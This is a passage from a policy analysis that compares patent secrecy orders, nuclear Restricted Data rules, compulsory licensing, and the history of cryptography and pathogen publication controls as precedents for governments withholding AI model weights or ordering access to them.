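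Gross first tested whether secrecy drove firms out of a field by comparing the change in each firm's patenting after the war with the share of its wartime applications that had become secret. Relative to its prewar record, a firm with all its applications in a field under secrecy orders was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. In 1946–50, it was 40 points among firms without a contract from the main wartime research agency and 67 points among small firms. He found no clear effect on firms with such contracts, which at least had the government as a customer.

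Gross then looked at later inventors, using citations, a patent's references to earlier related inventions. He compared patents kept secret for longer with those kept secret briefly. Officials had chosen the more important applications, which received more citations, so simply comparing secret patents with others would have made secrecy look beneficial. An application from 1940 could spend five years under an order, while one from early 1945 spent only months. Measured against ordinary patents of the same type and year, the secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive any later citation than those from 1940. This difference holds for inventors without government research contracts. Patents that officials had considered but not made secret showed no such pattern, so the secrecy itself seems to be the cause.

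Most of the lost citations would have come from inventions filed three or four years later, and the gap closed after that. Secrecy delayed inventors in building on the work but did not make them permanently forget it. Secrecy also reduced sales, as Gross found by searching the catalogues of Du Pont, a chemical company, for new chemical terms from patents. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with about 10% of those from ordinary patents, but the difference had gone by 1949.

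Secrecy also appears to have worked. Words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents became much more common in books and other patents from 1945, when the orders ended. Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples. This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but much weaker evidence that they stayed out of enemy hands, since a spy could have copied a secret application without affecting what was published. Gross also cannot separate the effect of the patent orders from that of other wartime security measures.

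The estimates of secrecy's harm to invention also have limits. US patents did not list citations before February 1947, so the earliest follow-on work is missing. Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and held the results as trade secrets, although Gross thinks this less likely because large firms, which could do so more easily, reacted less. He also could not estimate the effect on US invention as a whole. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small.

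### Restricted Data and the nuclear patent bar

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category of information called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the 1954 Act defines this as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition does not mention who produced the information or where. A physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home, without ever seeing a government document, has therefore produced Restricted Data. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government relied on this idea in 1979 when it sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb.

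Nuclear data is restricted by default until an official releases it, unlike patent information, which is restricted only if an official orders it. The U.S. Code requires the government to keep Restricted Data under continuous review and to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". This duty matters because the definition of Restricted Data includes data on energy production, and a civilian nuclear industry could hardly exist if all the physics behind it stayed secret.

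The 1946 Act also barred patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for using it or atomic energy in a military weapon. It revoked existing patents of this kind and promised their owners just compensation. The 1954 Act, which opened nuclear power to private companies, narrowed the bar. The U.S. Code section *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* now bars patents only on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon.

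Congress lets inventors patent inventions that have both civilian and military uses, but these patents give no rights against anyone who uses the invention in atomic weapons. Congress also provided for compulsory licences on some civilian nuclear patents. According to PolicyRisk's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a summary of the statute, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they apply for a patent in that time. The patent office gives the Department of Energy access to applications that concern atomic energy.

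The patent bar denies the inventor a monopoly but does not stop anyone from publishing the invention. The secrecy comes from the rules on Restricted Data. Likewise, a law that only denied intellectual property rights in dangerous models would not keep their weights private. It might even encourage publication, since the developer would have less to lose by publishing.

### Criticisms and the government's reasons

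The most common complaint against the Invention Secrecy Act is that its criteria are secret. An inventor who does not know what the agencies look for cannot avoid a sensitive field or argue that an official misapplied the rules. The government answers that a detailed list would show other countries which technologies it values most. This is a real example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but it does not justify hiding the whole list, and Britain publishes part of its own.

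Secret criteria are also easier to broaden. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect the nation's "economic security", after the House of Representatives raised the idea. Companies and lawyers' associations replied that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the patent system. The proposal would have turned a rule about weapons into industrial policy. A law on model weights with a vague ground such as "national interest" would be open to the same kind of expansion.

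The lack of independent review is a more serious fault, because the agencies have an incentive to be too cautious. Officials may be blamed for a disaster if they lift an order too early, but hardly anybody notices if an order lasts ten years too long. The wartime rules made this worse by letting any one of the four agencies have an invention made secret but requiring all four to agree before the patent office lifted the order. Gross quotes an official from 1945 who described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. The unilateralist's curse predicts this, since each agency could veto disclosure and the most fearful one prevailed.

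One can defend the system on the grounds that an ordinary court hearing could reveal the invention and that a judge may not know what a foreign army could do with it. A closed trial can solve the first problem, and in 1958 a federal appeals court held that the physicist Otto Halpern, who had invented a way of evading radar, could pursue his compensation claim that way. The second problem is a reason for a court to defer to the agency on technical questions, but not a reason to let the agency judge its own case. A panel with security clearances could at least check whether anyone had already published the same idea.

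Losses are hard to prove because a secret invention has no sales. Hansen points out that an inventor cannot recover speculative damages, and that an order may come before the product reaches the market. The order itself prevents the inventor from finding out what the invention would have earned, although the government can reasonably reply that most patents earn little and that taxpayers should not pay for every inventor's hoped-for earnings. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force over its secrecy orders in May 2014 and settled for $63,000 in December 2015. A fixed payment for each year of secrecy would be crude, but inventors would not have to prove what they might have earned, and agencies would have a reason to let old orders lapse.

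Secrecy orders on private inventors also face the constitutional objection that they are prior restraints on speech. Officials have issued such orders to private cryptographers, among others. As of 2013, the Federation of American Scientists knew of no court challenge on this ground, so the Act's long survival does not show that judges have approved it.

The government's strongest argument is that it uses secrecy orders sparingly, and mostly on military technology. Without them, the patent office would have to either publish the details of a new weapon or refuse to examine the application. Secrecy also need not be total, since the milder orders let the owner use the data in business and file in some allied countries. These points justify some power to impose secrecy, but they do not explain why the agencies need to exercise it with so little supervision.

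### The fit with model weights

Developers seldom seek patents on weights, so the Invention Secrecy Act would rarely apply to them. If a developer applied for a patent on a new training method and received a secrecy order, the order would cover the method and material information about it. It is doubtful that the order would also cover weights produced with the method, since people can use a model without learning how the developer trained it. The developer could avoid orders on later methods by keeping them as trade secrets. The Act would therefore mainly restrict developers who chose to disclose their inventions to the government.

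Congress could let officials issue a secrecy order for any unreleased model, even without a patent application. Several features of the 1951 Act would be worth keeping, including its graded orders, written notice to the developer and right to compensation, but its one-year term is too long. The proportionality test favours short holds, so an order should last for weeks and end unless an official outside the requesting agency extends it. The expiry date in Britain's public-safety rule is a better precedent than the American renewals.

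Gross's results give some support to a short hold. Secrecy delayed the grant of patents by about two and a half years for applications from 1940. It added no measurable delay for those from 1945, and later inventors cited these secret patents more than the 1940 ones. Brief secrecy seems to have done much less harm than long secrecy. But AI developers build on one another's work faster than chemists did in the 1940s, so a delay of six months could matter more to them. The firms that suffered most from wartime secrecy were small and had no government contracts, which suggests that small open-weight developers would bear much of the burden. Gross observes that established firms may gain when secrecy holds back their rivals.

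The Restricted Data category looks like a better fit than patent secrecy orders, because it covers private work even if nobody files a patent application. It may already apply to a few models. If a user could extract a detailed design for an atomic weapon from a model's weights, the government could argue that the weights contain Restricted Data. But that argument would not cover other dangers, such as hacking, and the developer could answer it by removing the nuclear material from the training data.

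A similar law for AI would need to define the models it covers, which is harder than defining nuclear secrets. An official can usually tell whether a document concerns the design of a bomb by reading it, but would have to test a model to find out what it can do, because nobody can tell from the numbers that make it up. The result would also depend on the tests. A definition based on the size of a model would be easier to apply, but it would include many harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. If all the models within the definition were secret from the moment they were created, their developers would need clearance before publishing anything, even a model for translating medical records.

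Congress barred patents on nuclear inventions useful "solely" in weapons and allowed them on the rest. No general-purpose AI model would fall under such a bar, since the same weights that find a flaw in a hospital's software also help its staff write letters. The Restricted Data category has no such limit and includes information about producing electricity, which advocates of restriction could cite in their favour. But civilian nuclear power was a small field in 1946, and the government already owned most of the knowledge in it. By contrast, millions of people had built their work around AI models before anyone proposed making the weights secret.

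Even if a bomb design leaks, governments can still control the plutonium or enriched uranium needed to build the weapon, because these materials are very hard to make. The nearest equivalent for AI is the computing power needed to run a very large model, but anyone can rent that from a commercial data centre. Controlling AI would therefore depend more on secrecy than controlling nuclear weapons ever did, and a single leak would do more damage.

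## Compulsory licensing of patents for public need

Compulsory licences open patented inventions to more users, unlike secrecy orders and nuclear rules, which keep inventions from the public. States have used these licences for about a century, under detailed treaty conditions, so they are good evidence of how far public need can override the rights of a technology's owner.

### The treaty conditions

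The oldest international rules are in Article 5A of the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty. It lets countries grant compulsory licences to prevent abuses of a patent, such as "failure to work", which roughly means that the owner does not put the invention to use in the country. Nobody can apply for a licence on this ground until four years after the patent application or three years after the grant, whichever is later. The owner can defeat the request by giving legitimate reasons for the inaction. A country may cancel the patent only if licences were not enough to stop the abuse, and it cannot begin to do so until two years after the first licence.

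Article 31 of the TRIPS agreement, which binds the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), regulates the procedure for granting a compulsory licence but does not limit the grounds. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, the members confirmed that each of them may choose its own grounds.

1. The authorities consider each case on its individual merits.
2. The would-be user first spends a reasonable time trying to get a licence on reasonable commercial terms. A state may waive this step in a national emergency, in other cases of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use.
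3. The licence covers only the purpose for which the state granted it, and lasts only as long as that purpose requires. It is non-exclusive, so the owner can go on selling, and it mainly serves the domestic market.
4. The owner receives "adequate remuneration", which reflects the economic value of the licence.
5. A court or another independent higher authority can review both the licence and the payment. The licence can end once the circumstances behind it have passed and are unlikely to return.

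An emergency removes only the duty to negotiate with the patent owner first. The state must still notify the owner as soon as it reasonably can, and the rules on payment and review still apply. A state can also grant a licence without an emergency, but the procedure usually takes longer. The conditions are looser where a court or regulator has found anti-competitive conduct. They are tighter for semiconductor technology, which a state may license only to correct such conduct or for public non-commercial use. A government therefore could not license a chip designer's patents to a commercial rival simply because AI chips were scarce.

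Compulsory licences had to mainly supply the domestic market, which made them almost useless to countries without drug factories. Article 31bis, a later amendment to the TRIPS agreement, lets one country license a medicine for export to another that cannot make it. The importing country tells the WTO which product it needs and how much. The manufacturer may make only that amount, must label it distinctively and must publish the quantities online before shipping. It pays the patent owner in the exporting country, at a rate based on the medicine's value to the importing country. The amendment covers only pharmaceutical products, so a country without AI developers could not use it to obtain a model.

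### American and European powers

The broadest American power is in 28 U.S.C. 1498, which lets federal agencies and contractors they authorise use any US patent without asking the owner. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot get a court order to stop the use. Article 44.2 of TRIPS permits this. The statute would let a contractor use a patented technique to defend a federal agency's network, but it would not help a private hospital defending its own.

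March-in rights apply only to inventions made with federal money. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on these inventions, but the agency that funded the research can require the owner to license another user, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists four grounds for doing so: the owner has failed to take effective steps to put the invention to practical use, left a health or safety need unmet, not satisfied federal requirements for public use, or not met the Act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

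Agencies have received about a dozen march-in requests since 1980 and have declined them all. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient up to $178,000 a year. The health department turned down one in March 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that march-in proceedings would take too long to lower the price effectively before the patents expired. In December 2023 NIST, the US standards agency, proposed guidance that would let agencies take price into account. About 91% of the 51,762 public comments supported it, but every university that commented opposed it. As of December 2025 NIST had no timetable for finishing the guidance.

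In the most recent attempt to use the power, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Harvard in August 2025 that the administration was starting the march-in process over its federally funded research (Klein, CNN). The dispute had little to do with drug prices, and a Harvard spokesperson told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the move was retaliation against the university for defending its rights. In February 2026, GAO reported that no agency had ever exercised march-in rights. The episode shows that officials can threaten to use a public-interest power without ever having to defend it in court. Such threats would be a larger problem with AI developers, who depend on the government for contracts and permits. However, march-in rights would rarely apply to their models, because most leading models are privately funded.

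Section 153 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed compulsory licensing of civilian nuclear patents. President Eisenhower had asked for this so that contractors with early access to the government's nuclear programme could not build a patent monopoly. The Atomic Energy Commission could declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy and licensing it was of primary importance to the purposes of the Act. The owner was entitled to a hearing and a royalty. Congress limited the section to patents with an application date before September 1979, so it is now mainly of historical interest. But it shows that the Act both kept weapons data secret and allowed the government to make owners share civilian inventions.

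The newest scheme is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025). It entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to *Access to inventions in EU emergencies* (2026), a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission can license a patent throughout the EU only after the EU has formally declared a crisis under one of its emergency laws, such as its public health law. The Commission must find that the product is indispensable and that voluntary agreements could not provide it in time. An advisory body gives a non-binding opinion, and the patent owner can comment before the decision. The licence sets a maximum quantity, forbids export and expires when the crisis ends. The Commission sets the fee after considering the economic value of the licence and any public money that helped develop the invention.

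The regulation does not apply to defence products and creates no duty to disclose trade secrets. ECTA (2025), a European association of intellectual property specialists, expected the scheme to be unusable in practice until the Commission adopted implementing rules. Like march-in rights, the scheme may matter more as a reason for owners to reach voluntary agreements than through actual use.

### The price of an HIV drug

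In May 2007, Brazil issued a compulsory licence for public non-commercial use of efavirenz, an HIV drug on which the American company Merck held the patent. Brazil had been paying about $1.59 a tablet, and Merck had offered to lower this to about $1.10. Under the licence, the government began buying a generic version from India for about 45 cents, 72% below the old price. For a patient who took one tablet a day, the annual cost fell from about $580 to $164. Merck received a royalty of 1.5%. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2012) quotes a statement in which the company called the decision an "expropriation of intellectual property" and warned that it would hurt patients who need new treatments.

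The price fell quickly because Indian companies already knew how to make the drug. A Brazilian state laboratory did not begin supplying its own version until 2009. The low price also does not resolve Merck's objection, which concerns drugs not yet invented. Two historical episodes provide better evidence on invention.

### German patents after the First World War

Moser and Voena studied what happened when American firms gained access to German chemical patents. German firms accounted for 70% of US patents on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. In October 1917 Congress allowed US firms to use enemy-owned patents that would help the war effort, and in November 1918 it confiscated all enemy-owned patents. The Chemical Foundation then licensed them to American firms for royalties, mostly between 1919 and 1922.

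The study covers 128,953 US patents from 1875 to 1939, in 19 classes of organic chemistry. The patent office divides these classes into 7,248 narrower subclasses, of which 336 contained at least one of the 727 licensed patents. Moser and Voena compared how American inventors' patenting changed in those 336 subclasses and in the others. Better scientific education and new tariffs also helped American chemists, but they affected both groups of subclasses, so the comparison should largely remove their influence.

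After the war, American inventors received 0.151 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence than the trend in the other subclasses would suggest. This is nearly 25% of the average of 0.619, although the study's headline estimate is a more conservative 20%. The full effect appeared only eight or nine years after licensing, apparently because firms had to learn by making the products. Du Pont's own licences had about four times as much effect on its patenting as licences that went to other firms.

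American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena tested this in several ways. French inventors, who could not get the licences, showed no similar increase in the same subclasses. Moser and Voena also repeated the analysis using all the patents that firms could have licensed, whether or not they did. The results suggest that firms tended to choose fields in which American chemists were weak, so the main estimate may be too low.

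Critics of compulsory licensing usually argue that it discourages the inventors who lose control of their work. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that the American licensing was associated with a 28% increase in German invention, perhaps because competition pushed German firms to invent more. But these firms lost their patents through a war and could hope that it would not happen again. Their response is therefore weak evidence of what a drug company would do if it expected a compulsory licence on every successful product.

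### The Bell System decree

In the second episode, the patent owner was a domestic monopolist, Bell, which controlled most of the American telephone system and made the equipment for it. The government sued Bell for shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market. The 1956 settlement required Bell to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other owners and used citations to compare how much later invention built on each group.

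In an earlier version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) estimated the increase in follow-on invention at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications, although the settlement was meant to open up the telephone equipment market. A likely explanation is that Bell remained both the dominant manufacturer and the dominant customer, so a rival with a free licence had hardly anyone to sell to.

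The Bell and German results both show that wider access to existing technology can increase later invention by enough to matter. Similarly, Gross's wartime study found that secrecy delayed follow-on work. Together, these findings suggest that keeping a technology from outside inventors holds back later invention, and a government should weigh that loss when it considers withholding a model. They don't show how large the loss would be for AI, where research moves much faster than it did in the chemical industry of the 1920s.

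### What a patent licence cannot do

Compulsory licensing shows that a state can override an owner's exclusive control for a public need, provided that it meets certain conditions. A government that wants power over advanced models can fairly cite this general principle and borrow the conditions, especially the limits on purpose and duration and the independent review. But in every case above, the state stopped an owner from excluding others so that a technology would be more widely available, whereas an order to withhold weights would stop a willing developer from sharing them. Compulsory licensing is therefore not a direct precedent for withholding. It gives more support to the opposite demand, that a developer who has withheld a model should have to let certain people use it.

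A compulsory patent licence is the wrong instrument for obtaining an AI model, because it does not include the model's secret weights. For a medicine, a licence is often enough, since the patent describes the compound and a competent manufacturer can work out how to produce it. But Article 31 of the TRIPS Agreement applies only to "the subject matter of a patent", and Article 39 requires WTO members to protect trade secrets. If a state licensed a developer's patented training method to a hospital, the hospital could lawfully train its own model, provided it had the data, the engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would still not have the developer's weights.

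American chemists had the same trouble with confiscated German patents. In a 1923 court test, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, could not produce the gout drug cincophen from one of them. The German firm BASF had left critical information about the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia out of its patent application, and US firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. The EU regulation does not clearly entitle licensees to such missing know-how. ECTA asked whether a licensee could obtain it by relying on the patent owner's duty not to undermine the licensing process, but the rule against forced disclosure of trade secrets makes this doubtful.

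TRIPS contains one narrow exception to its protection of secret information. Governments that require unpublished test data before approving certain new medicines or farm chemicals must protect the data against disclosure, "except where necessary to protect the public". A similar rule could let a regulator publish the results of a model's safety tests. It would not be a good basis for taking the model's weights, because they are the product itself and not test data.

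A law could go beyond patents and order a developer to transfer a model's weights. The recipient would then need far less know-how than a drug manufacturer does. But the usual limits on a compulsory licence would be much harder to enforce. A manufacturer can count the tablets it makes, and customs officers can look for specially labelled boxes at the border, but neither control works on a file that anyone with access can copy.

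### Ordering access to a withheld model

Suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and lets only its own staff use it. Criminals are using a weaker model to break into hospitals, and 400 hospitals want to use the better one to find the flaws in their software before the criminals do. The legislature has passed a law that follows the conditions of Article 31 but covers access to AI models instead of patents.

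The health ministry would first ask the developer to offer access on reasonable terms. If the attacks were already under way, it could skip this step and notify the developer at once. The order would name the hospitals, limit them to testing their own systems, and end after six months. The developer could sell access to others or continue to refuse them. An independent reviewer could cancel the order or change the fee.

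The order should require hosted access and leave the weights with the developer. If each of the 400 hospitals received a copy, with an independent 1% chance of theft during the six months, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98%. Sharing a well-protected computing centre would lower the risk, but there would be little reason to accept even that risk if hosted access met the need.

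Hosted access also makes the payment easier to calculate. If serving one hospital costs the developer $2,000 a month and similar commercial services charge $5,000, serving 400 hospitals for six months would cost $4.8 million, and the market price would be $12 million. Article 31 refers to economic value, which suggests a fee closer to the market price, though the state might pay less if public money had helped to develop the model. If the developer had to transfer the weights, the fee would also have to cover the possible loss of a trade secret worth far more than $12 million, and the developer could claim that the state had taken its property.

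The developer might still have a good reason to refuse. The Paris Convention lets a patent owner justify not using an invention, and a developer could similarly argue that its safeguards were not ready, or that a criminal with a stolen hospital account could turn the model against other targets. The reviewer would have to take these objections seriously, and could require identity checks and monitoring, or begin with ten hospitals. The order also differs in kind from a patent licence, because a patent owner only has to tolerate someone else's production, while the host of a model has to keep computers running and staff available for customers it did not choose. A closer parallel is the priority-rated order, which puts urgently needed products ahead of a company's other business. The EU regulation mentions such orders among the measures in existing crisis laws.

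A government that kept a model's weights from the public could still use an access order of this kind to require hosted access for defenders. The order would make the restriction less harmful and easier to justify under the proportionality test. It would do much less for researchers who need to examine or alter the weights.

### TRIPS provisions that allow restriction

Two other articles of TRIPS, neither about compulsory licences, favour restriction. Article 27.2 lets a country refuse patents on inventions if it needs to prevent their commercial exploitation to protect morality or "ordre public" (roughly, the basic security and order of society), which includes protecting life and health and avoiding serious damage to the environment. The country has to show that preventing exploitation is necessary, and cannot rely merely on its own law forbidding it. Showing necessity would be difficult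 if the country allowed the developer to sell hosted access to the same model.

Refusing a patent on a model would not keep the model private, just as the American bar on patents for atomic weapons does not itself keep their designs secret. Under Article 4quater of the Paris Convention, a country cannot refuse a patent just because its law restricts sales of the product. The right to exclude others under Article 28 of TRIPS does not guarantee that a patent owner may sell the invention, so an order to withhold a model would rarely conflict with the developer's patent rights.

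Article 73 is a general security exception. It lets a WTO member withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets the member take action it considers necessary to protect those interests, but only if the action relates to nuclear materials or to trade in arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers duties under the UN Charter. A model sold to an army might count as military supplies, and a government could invoke the emergency provision during a serious confrontation with another state. Ordinary criminal hacking would be much harder to fit into any of these categories.

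The phrase "it considers" gives a government wide discretion, but a WTO panel decided in 2020 that this has limits. Qatar had complained that Saudi Arabia failed to protect a Qatari broadcaster against piracy. The panel accepted that the breakdown in relations between the two countries was an emergency that excused measures keeping the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. The emergency did not excuse the failure to prosecute the pirates, because that failure had no plausible connection with Saudi security. The ruling never took formal effect, since Saudi Arabia appealed to a body that had too few judges to hear the case. Under the panel's reasoning, a government that invoked Article 73 over an AI model would need to explain how its action protected national security, and favouring a domestic developer would not be enough. The article would only excuse a breach of TRIPS, so the power to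 stop the developer from publishing would have to come from the country's own law.

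## Limits on publishing cryptography and pathogen research

A scientist who wants to publish a dangerous finding is in much the same position as a developer who wants to publish model weights, and governments have seldom had clear legal power to stop either. In cryptography (the making and breaking of codes) and pathogen research, officials have relied mostly on warnings, grant conditions and advice from expert boards.

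### The cryptography dispute of 1977–81

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the United States was done largely by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Then university researchers began to publish major advances, including public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, was preparing a symposium that included several cryptography papers. One of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn that presenting them could expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

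The threat had some basis in law. Military cryptography counted as a munition, and the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) explains that officials had applied export rules even to open scientific meetings inside the country, because foreigners might attend. The IEEE went ahead anyway. Faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them if the government prosecuted, but it took no action. Admiral Inman, then NSA director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

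The next intervention was official and came from the patent office. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer science professor. Six months later the office sent him a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act, with no reason, end date or route of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and officials withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October. Since agencies renew almost all secrecy orders, the publicity probably helped these inventors more than the formal review would have.

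The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much university research, that publishing the probable results of two proposals would seriously harm national security. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, an encryption method still widely used. The NSA suggested that they apply to it for funding instead, which would have let it review their work for secrecy. The NSF funded both men. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

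According to Wallerstein, the government feared that open research would give foreign states codes that the NSA could not break, alert them to weaknesses in their own codes and help them attack American ones. Codes stay in use for decades, so a paper could compromise equipment that the government could not quickly replace. But he also pointed out that too much secrecy could harm national security, because businesses needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage. This second argument has held up well, since online banking and shopping depend on methods that academics published in those years. The NSA was badly placed to give that benefit its full weight, because its work included reading other people's messages.

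### Voluntary review

In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected a system that would have required authors to send the NSA every paper on cryptography before publication. They had not sought security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

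In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group proposed a voluntary scheme in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to comply, even after an appeal. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge of use against actual systems, and that a voluntary scheme might be the first step towards a compulsory one.

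By 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA raised concerns about two of them and settled both cases with the authors. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share. The low number of objections could mean that the NSA found the few dangerous papers, that there was little to find, or that authors with sensitive results did not send them in. The NSA was not satisfied, because a journal's referees could read a manuscript while NSA staff were still reviewing it. It worried most about a "blockbuster" paper that would reveal a radical breakthrough before anyone could intervene.

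Nobody formally abolished the scheme. The National Research Council described it in 1996 as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes over the years and apparently no lasting harm to academic research. But it became less important as the field grew. The group had designed it for a few dozen American researchers who mostly knew one another, and by the mid-1980s companies were selling hundreds of encryption products and important work was also coming from abroad. Landau describes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* how three Israeli computer scientists found a way for people to prove that they know a secret without revealing it. They had already presented the result at conferences when the US government put a secrecy order on their patent application, so the order could not keep it secret, and officials soon withdrew it.

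### NSDD-189 and federally funded research

These disputes, and similar ones in other fields, led the National Academy of Sciences to review the subject. Its 1982 report concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. In September 1985, President Reagan adopted much of this advice in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

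The directive says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research, industrial development and product design. If national security requires control over such research at a federally funded university or laboratory, the government must classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research of this kind unless a statute allows it. The directive also tells agencies to consider classification before they award a grant, so that scientists do not learn only after doing the work that their results are secret. The White House reaffirmed the directive in 2001, after the September 11 attacks.

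NSDD-189 deliberately leaves little room for intermediate categories such as "sensitive but unclassified". An official who is uneasy about a paper must either classify it under formal rules or leave it unrestricted. This protects scientists from vague pressure but makes it hard for officials to arrange a short delay or limited circulation. The directive makes an exception for restrictions set by statute, so export controls still apply.

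The directive would not cover most leading AI models. A company that trains a commercial model with its own money falls outside the definition both because it is developing a product and because it has no federal grant. A university that trained an open-weight model with an NSF grant would have a much better claim to coverage. But the directive binds agencies and gives nobody a right to publish, and a president can withdraw it.

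### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the patients with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists disagreed about whether it ever could. Two laboratories with funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set out to answer this using ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do.

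At Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, Ron Fouchier's team mutated a virus from an Indonesian patient and passed it from one ferret to the next ten times, until it could spread through the air to animals in neighbouring cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built a hybrid virus with a mutated surface protein from H5N1 and the remaining genes from the 2009 pandemic virus. It also spread through the air between ferrets. None of the ferrets that caught either virus through the air died.

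Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September 2011, before anyone decided what he could publish. The two papers went to the journals *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review them. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012 flu researchers also agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

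Officials found no workable way to send the redacted details to the right people around the world while keeping them from everybody else. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured eventually publishing the papers in full. Both teams revised their papers to make clearer that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested, and to explain how knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. In March the board reviewed the revised papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's.

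The Dutch government had a stronger tool in export controls. It held that Fouchier needed a licence to send his manuscript to an American journal, because doing so exported controlled technology under EU rules. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court. A district court upheld it in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and no longer had a stake in the case. The courts therefore never settled whether a state may require an export licence for a scientific paper.

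The review delayed publication by about half a year and hid nothing permanently. The delay helped somewhat, since the papers became clearer and the government wrote a policy for similar cases. But the board had recommended an arrangement that did not exist. A gated download of a model's weights also has to be prepared in advance, because somebody has to decide who qualifies, check them and send them the files lawfully across borders. Setting this up takes much longer than the few weeks a developer and a government might spend arguing about a release.

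### US policy on risky pathogen research since 2014

After the bird flu dispute, American policy moved from reviewing finished papers to reviewing experiments before they begin. In October 2014 the government paused funding for research, often called "gain-of-function" research, that was expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for proposals that might create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

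In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, which was to take effect a year later. It divided the work into two categories. The first covered experiments with listed pathogens and toxins that could produce certain dangerous outcomes, such as resistance to treatment. The second covered work likely to create or enhance a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. A scientist would make the first assessment, the university would check it, and the funding agency would have to accept a plan for reducing the risks. The government department would also review research in the second category.

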